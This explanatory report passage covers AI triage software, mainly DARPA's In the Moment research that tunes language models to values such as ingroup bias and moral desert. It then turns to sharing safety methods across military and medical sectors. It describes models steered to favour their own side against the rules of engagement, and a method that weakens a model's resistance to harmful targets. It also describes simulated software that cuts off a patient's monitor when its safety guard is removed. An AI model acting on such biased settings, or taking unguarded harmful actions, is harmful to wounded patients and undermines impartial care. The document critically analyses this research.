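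The adult rule can also give a child too low a priority. If the girl took only 12 breaths a minute, START would still class her as delayed, but JumpSTART would class her as immediate. The rescue breaths matter most because an injured child's breathing often stops before the heart does, so a few breaths may save a child whom START would count as dead.

When a patient's age is unknown, Romig advises using JumpSTART if the patient looks like a child and START if the patient looks like a young adult. A nurse can judge this at a glance, but software needs either a person to enter that judgement or a tested way of estimating age.

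Neither rule takes account of a patient's nationality, uniform or conduct.

### The In the Moment program

START might put six patients in the immediate group when the hospital has only two surgeons, and experienced doctors may disagree about whom to treat first. In 2022 DARPA announced In the Moment, a program to build software for such decisions. Engineers usually test AI by comparing its answers with the correct ones. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that this is impossible when trusted experts disagree. The program instead measures how closely the software's decisions resemble those of people the armed forces already trust.

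The program's call for proposals, DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), is for software that can make these decisions without human supervision. One of its examples is a combat hospital led by a senior trauma surgeon, who would probably be held responsible for the software's decisions. Developers would tune the software to decide as that surgeon would.

DARPA defines a decision-maker attribute as a characteristic, such as willingness to take risks, that indicates which outcomes people prefer or how they reach decisions. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that attributes are separate from an expert's competence and can include values. No standard list exists because researchers are still looking for the attributes that best predict trust.

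*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of a triage system that can be set to follow different values. The researchers wrote 62 triage scenarios and labelled the possible choices as high or low on one of six attributes. They then instructed language models to decide as someone high or low on that attribute would. The best model made a matching choice 83.0% of the time when the target was high and 86.4% when it was low.

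*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version by the same company, Kitware. The language model rates each option from 0 to 100 on an attribute. Ordinary arithmetic, rather than the model, then selects the option whose rating is closest to the target.

Their example concerns an army medic with two patients, a soldier from the medic's own unit with substantial internal injuries and an enemy with a severe puncture wound in the thigh. The rules of engagement require the medic to treat Americans and others neutrally. The target for the attribute "ingroup bias" is 90. The model rates treating the soldier at 100 and treating the enemy at 0, so the software chooses to treat the soldier because 100 is closer to the target. The stated reason is the soldier's closer group affiliation.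 Without a target, the model chose to treat the enemy, and the stated reason was the rules of engagement.

The program's attributes therefore include favouring one's own side. They also include judging who deserves care, as shown in the lists from Hu and colleagues, Adams and colleagues, and the program's evaluation team (McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*).

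| List | Favouring one's own side | Judging who deserves care | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Fairness (at its low end) | Moral desert | Protocol focus, risk aversion, continuing care, utilitarianism |
| Adams and colleagues | Ingroup bias | Moral judgment | Quality of life, value of life |
| McVay and colleagues | Affiliation focus | Merit focus | Personal safety, search or stay |

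"Search or stay" describes how strongly a medic prefers looking for more casualties over treating those already found. None of the lists includes an attribute about children.

*ALIGN* (2025) includes a scenario in which a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. An untuned model treats the thief first, but a model tuned for high moral desert chooses the other patient because of their greater "moral merit".

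Britain tested the same ideas with DARPA in October 2025, in trials at Colchester and Brize Norton that Dstl describes in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. The researchers examined whether medics would treat an attacker or a victim first, and whether they would favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries were comparable.

Studying these attributes does not mean that DARPA or Dstl approves of them. Some medics probably favour their own side, and researchers have to measure this bias to find out how many do. The program also has a team for law, ethics and policy. But besides measuring the bias in people, the developers have built software that can reproduce it.

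### Whether medics trust software that decides as they do

The main measure of success is whether people would hand decisions over to the software. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe three rounds of experiments. They represented each person's attribute as a probability distribution, because someone who usually tries to save the most lives won't do so every time. In a test with 32 medical professionals, a closer match between person and software did not predict trust. After the team improved the scenarios, a closer match on saving the most lives predicted trust, but a closer match on concern for patients' later quality of life did not. Both predicted trust when the team rescored the same data by a new method. The quality-of-life result appeared only after rescoring, so it needs confirmation from new participants.

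McVay and colleagues tested 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, who did not choose the software's settings. When they had to choose between software matched to their profile and an untuned version, they picked the matched version 85% of the time. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives 85% as the goal for the program's second phase, up from 60%. The link between the match and trust ratings was weaker, with a correlation of about 0.23, so the match accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

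This is reasonable evidence that medics prefer to delegate to software that decides as they do, but not that more patients would survive. A medic who favours soldiers is therefore likely to trust software that does the same, so a hospital can't treat its staff's trust as a sign that the software is fair.

### A perfect score for any profile

Adams and colleagues score the match as 1 minus the gap between the target and the average value of the software's choices, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In their example, they label treating the soldier as 100 for ingroup bias and treating the enemy as 10. If one hospital sets the target at 100 and another sets it at 10, the software treats the soldier in the first and the enemy in the second, and scores 1 in both.

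The more elaborate score that Cohn and colleagues use has the same limitation. It is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ by comparing each with their average. Suppose one medic favours the unit's own soldiers in 80% of evenly matched cases and another does so in 50%. The divergence between them is about 0.07 in either order, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Impartial software therefore loses as many points for failing to match a biased medic as biased software does for failing to match an impartial one.

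A low target for ingroup bias doesn't make the software impartial either. The soldier's internal injuries may well be more urgent than the enemy's thigh wound. If so, a doctor who considered only medical need would treat the soldier, but that choice would still be labeled extreme bias. If ingroup bias were the only attribute in the profile and the target were 0, the software would pick the enemy even if the soldier were dying. Impartial software would ignore which side a patient is on, and no target on this scale makes it do that.

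Kitware's researchers have also made it easier to aim for profiles that most people would reject. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu et al., 2025) tested the rating method on everyday moral questions. Language models instructed to match a target did worse when it called for low regard for values such as care and fairness, because their training had pushed them the other way. With the rating method, accuracy was modest but about the same for high and low targets. This helps if the aim is to match any user, but it also removes some of the model's resistance to a bad target. The paper warns that malicious users could apply similar methods.

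Researchers outside the program have designed scores with the same purpose. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) measures how well a triage model can be aligned with any "given preference function". Such scores help verify whether the software follows its profile. Validating the profile itself requires reasons from outside the score, and for military triage some of these are in the law.

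### Medical need and the rules at the gate

Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects wounded members of armed forces, including the enemy's. It forbids adverse treatment based on nationality and similar grounds, and allows "only urgent medical reasons" to determine who is treated first. Article 10 of the First Additional Protocol applies the same principle to all the wounded, including civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers this principle customary law, which would bind the United States too.

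A target of 90 for ingroup bias is incompatible with this duty. So is a high target for merit focus, since blame is not a medical reason. If a 15-year-old is wounded while planting a bomb, doctors should rank that patient by injuries alone. Using affiliation even to break ties is hard to defend, because the hospital could use order of arrival or draw lots instead.

The duty limits pediatric values as well as military ones. Being a child is not in itself a medical reason to be treated before a soldier with equally urgent injuries, even though many people would want the child to go first. Doctors can use the best interests of the child to guide that child's treatment, but not to decide who is treated first. Age does matter when it changes what a medical sign means, as it does for breathing rates in JumpSTART.

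Military hospitals also have medical rules of eligibility, which determine whom they admit. Idenburg and colleagues explain that these rules let hospitals admit civilians only when their life, a limb or their eyesight is in danger. A soldier with mild pneumonia may therefore get a bed while a child with the same illness is sent home. In practice, the Dutch staff treated many children with less serious conditions. Idenburg and colleagues consider the Netherlands legally obliged to care for civilians where local health care has collapsed.

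On paper, eligibility rules determine who is admitted, and staff must then rank patients by medical need. The two are harder to separate when beds run out. The Dutch hospital had two intensive care beds, and one young patient with burns stayed for 46 days. A commander who expects a battle tomorrow may want to keep a bed empty for a soldier who hasn't yet been wounded, but a ranking of today's patients doesn't account for future casualties.

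The ethicist Michael Gross argued in 2017 that eligibility rules favouring a force's own members conflict with impartial care, but that soldiers' special obligations to their comrades can justify some preference. Those obligations give an army good reason to provide enough beds for its soldiers, but weaker reason to pass over a child who is already in the hospital and more badly hurt. If a commander does reserve a bed, the commander should do so openly and by name rather than through a setting in the triage software, where the decision would look like a medical judgement.

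### Which values should be adjustable

Adjustable values seem well suited to a shared methodology. Two sectors could use the same software, the same way of recording priorities and the same test of whether the software follows them, while each supplied its own profile of values. DARPA argues that "one-size-fits-all" values won't work for the armed forces, because situations and commanders' intentions change.

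Developers also cannot avoid the problem by leaving the values out. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) examined a deployed triage tool whose default behaviour was unsafe, largely because of how it turned its assessments into decisions rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The paper recommends stating in ordinary language how much each kind of error matters, which would at least let hospital staff debate those priorities.

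The objection is that a control that lets a surgeon change the software's level of caution may also let a commander change which patients it favors. The pressure to favor some patients would be greatest after an attack, when staff are angry and their friends are among the wounded. An audit might still find that the software matched its approved profile almost perfectly. *DecisionFlow* (2025), by another research group, includes both high and low fairness among its targets for military triage, so the ability to tune a model for unfairness isn't limited to one contractor.

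Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different settings. The law restricts the grounds on which doctors may rank patients but leaves many purely medical questions open. For example, doctors may reasonably disagree about whether to spend an hour on one critical patient or treat three who are less badly hurt. For a hospital of this kind, the settings could be divided as follows.

| Setting | Adjustable? | Reason |
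|---|---|---|
| Limits for breathing and other vital signs | Yes, by age, on pediatric specialists' advice | The same reading means different things in a child and an adult |
| Caution, and readiness to leave a current patient for a new one | Yes, by the senior doctor | Good doctors disagree, and the answer depends on staff and supplies |
| Saving the most lives or treating the worst injured first | Yes, but decided and published beforehand | Both are medical aims, but staff should not switch between them to help a particular patient |
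| Expected quality of life | Only as far as it shows whether treatment will work | A wider setting could count against disabled children |
| The patient's side, unit or nationality | No | Not a medical reason |
| The patient's blame or merit | No | Not a medical reason |

Quality of life is the most difficult entry. Cohn and colleagues write that people who score high on it favour patients who are expected to recover well enough to return to duty or daily life. Doctors have to consider whether an operation will help, but a return to duty is a military benefit that no child can offer. A child who used a wheelchair before the attack should not rank lower for that reason.

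"No" in the table has to mean that the control doesn't exist, not that it is set to zero. The simplest way to ensure this is to withhold information about a patient's side and conduct from the software. That isn't enough, because the software may infer them from other details. Body armour changes the pattern of a soldier's wounds, for example, and the notes may mention where a patient was found or what language they speak.

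The hospital therefore also needs to test whether affiliation or blame affects the order of treatment. Engineers can run the software on a set of patient records, change only the details that reveal either one, and run it again. The order must stay the same. They can repeat the test by changing patients' ages, and the order should then change only when a medical rule such as JumpSTART justifies it. Wounds are harder to test because they reveal which patients wore armour but also determine how urgently each one needs a surgeon.

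## Deciding what to share between sectors and what to keep separate

A military hospital can decide for itself which settings in its triage software staff may change. People who write a general methodology make a similar choice for hospitals and armed forces they will never visit. They have to decide which parts every sector should use unchanged, which parts each sector should add to, and which parts each should write for itself.

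### The argument for one methodology

People who want a single methodology can argue from four premises:

- Too few people know how to assess autonomous systems, and a common method would let each of them work in more places.
- People in one sector can learn from mistakes in another if they can follow each other's work.
- Some companies supply both hospitals and armed forces, and would no longer have to prepare the same evidence twice.
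- Systems that learn from data go wrong in similar ways wherever people use them.

If all this is true, separate methods waste scarce effort and lead people to repeat avoidable mistakes.

There is a shortage of assessors, at least in defence. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026) describes a lack of qualified and experienced staff as the most persistent obstacle to better safety in the British armed forces. In *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) report hearing similar complaints about AI assurance. But they also explain that the work takes legal, ethical and sector knowledge as well as technical skill, and that defence contractors may need security clearance. Suppose an assessment takes 100 days, of which 40 go on software, data and statistics. If a shared method halved those 40 days, the whole job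 would still take 80. That would be a useful saving, but a hospital's assessor would still need knowledge of the defence sector, and perhaps security clearance, to assess weapons.

Lessons from one sector can apply to another, but people don't always use them. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, which reported in 2001, heard that railway companies relied on consultants to write their safety cases, wrote them mainly to satisfy the rules, and had auditors who followed paper trails. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists the same faults in military safety cases, including one that contractors prepared for the Nimrod aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Both sectors already used the term "safety case", so a shared vocabulary alone would not have helped, and somebody needs the job of carrying lessons between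 sectors.

A few suppliers work in both sectors. Palantir, the maker of Maven, also supplies a data platform to the NHS, and soldiers and doctors can use the same language models. It makes sense for military and medical customers to accept one set of tests for a shared component, such as an operating system. Sharing tests saves much less for complete products, since the makers of oxygen controllers rarely sell interceptors. A supplier with one certificate for two markets also has a commercial reason to exaggerate what the certificate covers. Some of Karner and colleagues' interviewees already saw a conflict of interest in vendors vouching for their own products.

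The premise that different sectors share the same faults is the best supported. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, covers behaviour that depends on data, unexpected behaviour, and people's tendency to assume that machines understand. None of these problems is specific to nuclear power. A hospital and an air-defence unit could use the same list of faults and many of the same tests, though they would disagree about how much each fault matters.

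### The argument against

Opponents of a single methodology fear that its developers would weaken the requirements until every sector could accept them. Karner and colleagues report a related concern, that common criteria for all types of AI may miss some risks and over-restrict fairly harmless uses. This is a good objection to a method that contains only what the sectors agree on, but a weaker one to a method with blanks that each sector must fill.

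A shared certificate could also make borrowed credibility more common. Karner and colleagues found that some buyers may assume every system they procure has already passed assurance. Printing the operating context on the certificate would help buyers who read it, but probably not the ones who make that assumption.

The remaining fear is that people will fill in a general form without thinking about the machine. British military aviation has a well-documented example.

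### How the Nimrod safety case became a paper exercise

The Nimrod lost over Afghanistan in 2006 caught fire when leaking fuel met a hot pipe. Its safety case was about 18 months old. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes several of the errors in it.

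| What the safety case claimed | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system for detecting and putting out fires protected the area where the fire later started | The area had neither kind of protection |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the outside of the pipe cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing from some sections |
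| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

Mechanics and aircrew could have corrected most of these claims. But Haddon-Cave found that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at the manufacturer, BAE Systems. About 40% of the hazards were still open when officials signed off the case during a slide presentation. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

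All four claims in the table are well formed. An engineer could produce the one about fire protection by filling in the pattern "{barrier} protects {area} against {hazard}". The Nimrod safety case shows how much harm people can do when they write about a machine they don't know well, though it isn't direct evidence against sharing, because its method didn't come from another sector. A general method with ready-made patterns makes it easier for people who don't know the machine to write something convincing. The Military Aviation Authority advises organisations to worry when all the safety cases in a field start to look the same, because people may be forcing each problem into a structure that reviewers have accepted before.

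Haddon-Cave, who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. There is little evidence on whether they work. Sujan (2016) notes criticism that studies have not shown safety cases to be an effective regulatory tool. Wilkinson, responding to a critical paper by Nancy Leveson, explains that nobody can count the accidents a safety case prevented, and complains that critics focus more on the Nimrod than on the method's successes.

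### What has changed since the review

The British government accepted 80 of the Haddon-Cave review's 84 recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014). It set up the Authority as a single regulator in April 2010. New rules introduced duty holders, one safety case for each type of aircraft, and a common risk matrix. *The Military Aviation Authority's Approach to Defence Aviation Risk Management* (Carr and Allan, 2012) states that the people who own a risk are now the people responsible for those exposed to it. The government refused to rename safety cases "risk cases", which Haddon-Cave had recommended so that the people writing them would concentrate on managing risk and stop assuming safety.

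The new rules did not solve the problem by themselves. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* marked many of the changes complete by 2012 but noted that the regulator had never been fully staffed. Seven years later, the Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* reported that organisations still defined and understood safety cases poorly. A team that starts its safety case after the design is final can usually only justify that design. The authority now wants teams to begin the case while an aircraft is still a concept, define the operating context before anything else, and keep the argument up to date.

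The Defence Safety Authority still sees people treat meetings, reports and expressions of confidence as proof that they have controlled a risk. It rated safety assurance as "limited" in five of eight defence organisations in 2025–26. Air Command was one of the three with a better rating, which fits the idea that the reforms helped aviation, although one year's ratings can't establish that. The authority also found that most failures came from people not applying existing policy rather than from gaps in it. Adopting a shared methodology would therefore add policy to armed forces that already struggle to apply what they have.

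### How rule-makers have divided the subject

Engineers have shared a general safety standard, IEC 61508, for decades. It covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, and the process, railway and car industries have built their own standards on it. Its 2010 edition excludes medical equipment that complies with IEC 60601, the family of standards for electrical medical devices. One good reason to keep medical equipment separate is that factory machines, unlike many medical devices, can often shut down safely. The maker of an oxygen controller can still borrow techniques from IEC 61508.

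The European Union's AI Act of 2024 separates military and civilian systems more sharply. Article 2(3) excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the air-defence system falls outside the Act. The Act applies if a supplier also sells a military system for civilian use, and its introductory text says that humanitarian use can also bring a military system within scope. A European military hospital that uses its triage software on local children might therefore have to comply.

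A medical device can fall under both the AI Act and medical device law. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment under device law. An oxygen controller that follows written rules probably does not count as AI under the Act, because it does not infer how to produce its outputs. The learned component that judges whether a low reading is genuine probably does. Its maker would then have to meet both sets of requirements, though the Act allows a single assessment and one set of technical documents.

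This overlap may shrink. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products by up to a year, to August 2028. In December it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of those rules would no longer apply to them directly. Lawmakers worked on these changes during 2026, so manufacturers should take their deadlines from the current text of the law, not older guidance.

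Britain starts from civil rules and adds to them, as with the "military delta" in JSP 936. Where the law exempts the armed forces, ministers' policy is to achieve results at least as good as the law would require, as far as reasonably practicable. That policy is under pressure. The Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026), which covers drones and defences against them, identifies the overlap between civilian and military regulation as one source of complexity. The ministry wants rules that are "as permissive and simple as possible", but recognises that safety is essential. It asks industry about delays, costs and barriers, but not about who would bear more risk if a rule were removed. Such a review could remove useful safeguards as well as duplicate paperwork.

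American policy has also moved towards speed. In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to treat slow testing and certification as obstacles to remove, and to seek contracts that allow any lawful use of AI models. The directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, but an ordered update to it is still pending. If a methodology depended on Pentagon policy for its safeguards, a defense secretary could remove them by signing a new policy, whereas a hospital can't waive medical device law.

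There is no international treaty on autonomous weapons that could supply a common minimum. The United Nations expert group has been drafting elements of a possible agreement and is due to report to a conference in November 2026. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all others support. For now, developers have to rely on the general law of war and on national policy.

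### What comparisons across sectors have found

techUK's *A Maturing AI Assurance Ecosystem* (2025) compares assurance in justice, finance, education, health and defence. techUK is a trade association for technology companies, and its comparison draws on discussions at its own events. It recommends building on existing frameworks, adapting them to each sector's duties, and setting up formal ways to pass on lessons, including joint pilot projects. This is close to the idea of a common method with supplements. In techUK's summary, concern about child protection appears under education, while the part on health refers more broadly to vulnerable patients. A children's hospital might therefore learn as much from schools as from hospitals for adults.

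techUK describes all five sectors as having a low appetite for risk, but Karner and colleagues found large differences even within defence and security. Their evidence comes from a literature review and 15 interviews with officials and suppliers between August and October 2025. Police forces were fairly cautious about AI, while the armed forces' willingness to take risks depended partly on the need for an advantage in war. Intelligence agencies did most of their assurance themselves. The police had paid outsiders to test facial recognition, and people in the wider defence ministry described its AI assurance as immature. One interviewee said that assurance means "different things to different people", from narrow technical testing to a much broader process.

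The study did not cover health care, and 15 interviews can't show how common each practice is. But if police forces and armies in one country differ this much, a single supplement for "defence and security" would probably be too broad. Interviewees found JSP 936 useful for starting discussions but wanted more detail. Karner and colleagues recommend that each sector set general requirements and then turn them into specific benchmarks.

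Varlamis, Zindros and colleagues (2026) went further in *SEAL-DT* and built the same framework into five very different simulations. Each includes a digital twin, a computer model of a real system that takes in observations of it. The simulations cover forged messages to a traffic light, unapproved devices in a public place, an attack on an industrial tank, a break-in at a smart home, and a hacked patient monitor in a hospital.

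All five follow the same steps, from writing down the scope and assumptions to testing and reporting. They also share a rule for turning alarms into actions. Software that detects an attack may only request a response, and a separate guard, written Γ, decides what happens:

applied action = Γ(requested action, capability, authority, safe(state))

The guard checks whether the system can carry out the request, whether someone has authorised it, and whether it would be safe in the present state. In the hospital case, the software detects a patient monitor sending unusual amounts of data to an unfamiliar destination and requests that the monitor be isolated from the network. The guard blocks the request because the patient depends on the monitor and has no backup. It allows the isolation if an approved backup is running. When Varlamis and colleagues removed the guard, the software isolated the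 monitor with no backup in place.

The guard can also limit the damage when detection is poor. In 100 simulated runs of the traffic-light case, the detector caught an average of only 28% of attacks, but no attack changed the lights. Some of the undetected messages may have been lost in transit, so the guard may not have blocked them all.

The formula is the same in every case, but the definitions of "safe" and "authority" differ. Hospital experts have to specify which devices are essential and what counts as a backup, and traffic engineers have to supply the minimum time for each phase of the lights. Varlamis and colleagues included no weapons or pediatric devices, but an air-defence team could use the same guard to check a request to fire against the commander's limits and the positions of civilian aircraft. When the hospital's guard blocks a request, the patient stays connected to a working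 monitor, even if the intruder is connected too. Blocking a request to fire, however, may let a missile through.

Varlamis and colleagues wrote all 114 tests and ran them on invented data. Every test passed, which is good evidence that one framework can describe unlike systems, but the results don't show that it makes any of them safer. The team now proposes a small common core for things such as identifiers, event records and evidence logs, with separate packages for physical behaviour and safety rules. They warn that merging the packages too early would hide important differences, while keeping everything separate would let duplicated parts become inconsistent. Measures with the same name can also measure different things in different cases.

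### A procedure for a reviewer

A reviewer can decide what to share by taking a methodology apart and testing each item:

1. Fill in the item for one real system from each sector, with help from people who operate and maintain that system.
2. Swap the two answers, and ask specialists in each sector what would go wrong if they used the other's.
3. If the swap does no harm, share the item. If both sectors need the same question but different answers, share the question and put the answers in sector supplements. If a ready-made answer could hurt someone, or the question itself would mislead one sector, keep the item separate and leave no default.
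4. Write down who made the decision, why, and what would reopen it, such as a change in the law or an accident.

The swap is the most informative step. When an oxygen controller loses its sensor signal, it returns to a level that a nurse chose and sounds an alarm. If an air-defence crew borrowed the rule "return to the last approved setting", their system might keep firing under limits that a commander set before an airliner entered the area. The table applies the procedure to the main parts of a methodology.

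| Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Share | "Hazard", "claim" and "evidence" can do the same job in both sectors. Words such as "robust" need an example of a failure each time. |
| Steps | Share, with a supplement | Both sectors need to define the context, find hazards and test. Weapons also need a legal review, and medical devices need clinical evidence and consent. |
| Argument patterns | Share, with a supplement | Patterns about data and software transfer well. Those about benefit and fairness can leave out an enemy pilot or a child's own wishes. |
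| Tools | Share | A model checker or evidence log needs no knowledge of medicine or war. Each sector still has to supply its own rules and test data. |
| Definitions of harm | Keep separate | Injuring an attacker may be the purpose of a weapon, while a patient's injury always needs a medical justification. |
| Thresholds | Keep separate | An acceptable error rate depends on exposure, consequences, and who benefits. A default would look like official approval. |
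| Fallback behaviour | Keep separate | Holding fire, holding an oxygen level and switching off can each be deadly in the wrong place. |
| Sign-off | Share, with a supplement | Both sectors need a named person who can refuse. They differ over who may speak for the people at risk. |

Some reviewers would keep argument patterns separate as well, given what happened with the Nimrod. That would protect against careless copying, but each sector would have to work out separately how to argue about training data. A compromise is to share only patterns for technical claims and require teams to give a written reason for every blank they fill and every branch they delete. NHS Digital's supplement to AMLAS shows that this kind of division can work, provided someone updates the supplement whenever the general method changes.

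Sign-off could be kept separate, because a parent and a commander have very different authority and a shared form may make their signatures look equivalent. If a form is shared, signatories should state whom they represent and whether anyone at risk, such as an airline passenger, has no representative.

Finally, the reviewer should pick several claims that people's lives depend on and check them on the equipment itself, together with someone who works with it every day. On the ward, they could disconnect the sensor from a controller that is not attached to a baby and time how long a nurse takes to arrive. On the base, they could cut the link to civil flight data during an exercise with the launchers disconnected. Anyone who had checked the Nimrod this way could have seen that the compartment had no fire suppression system.
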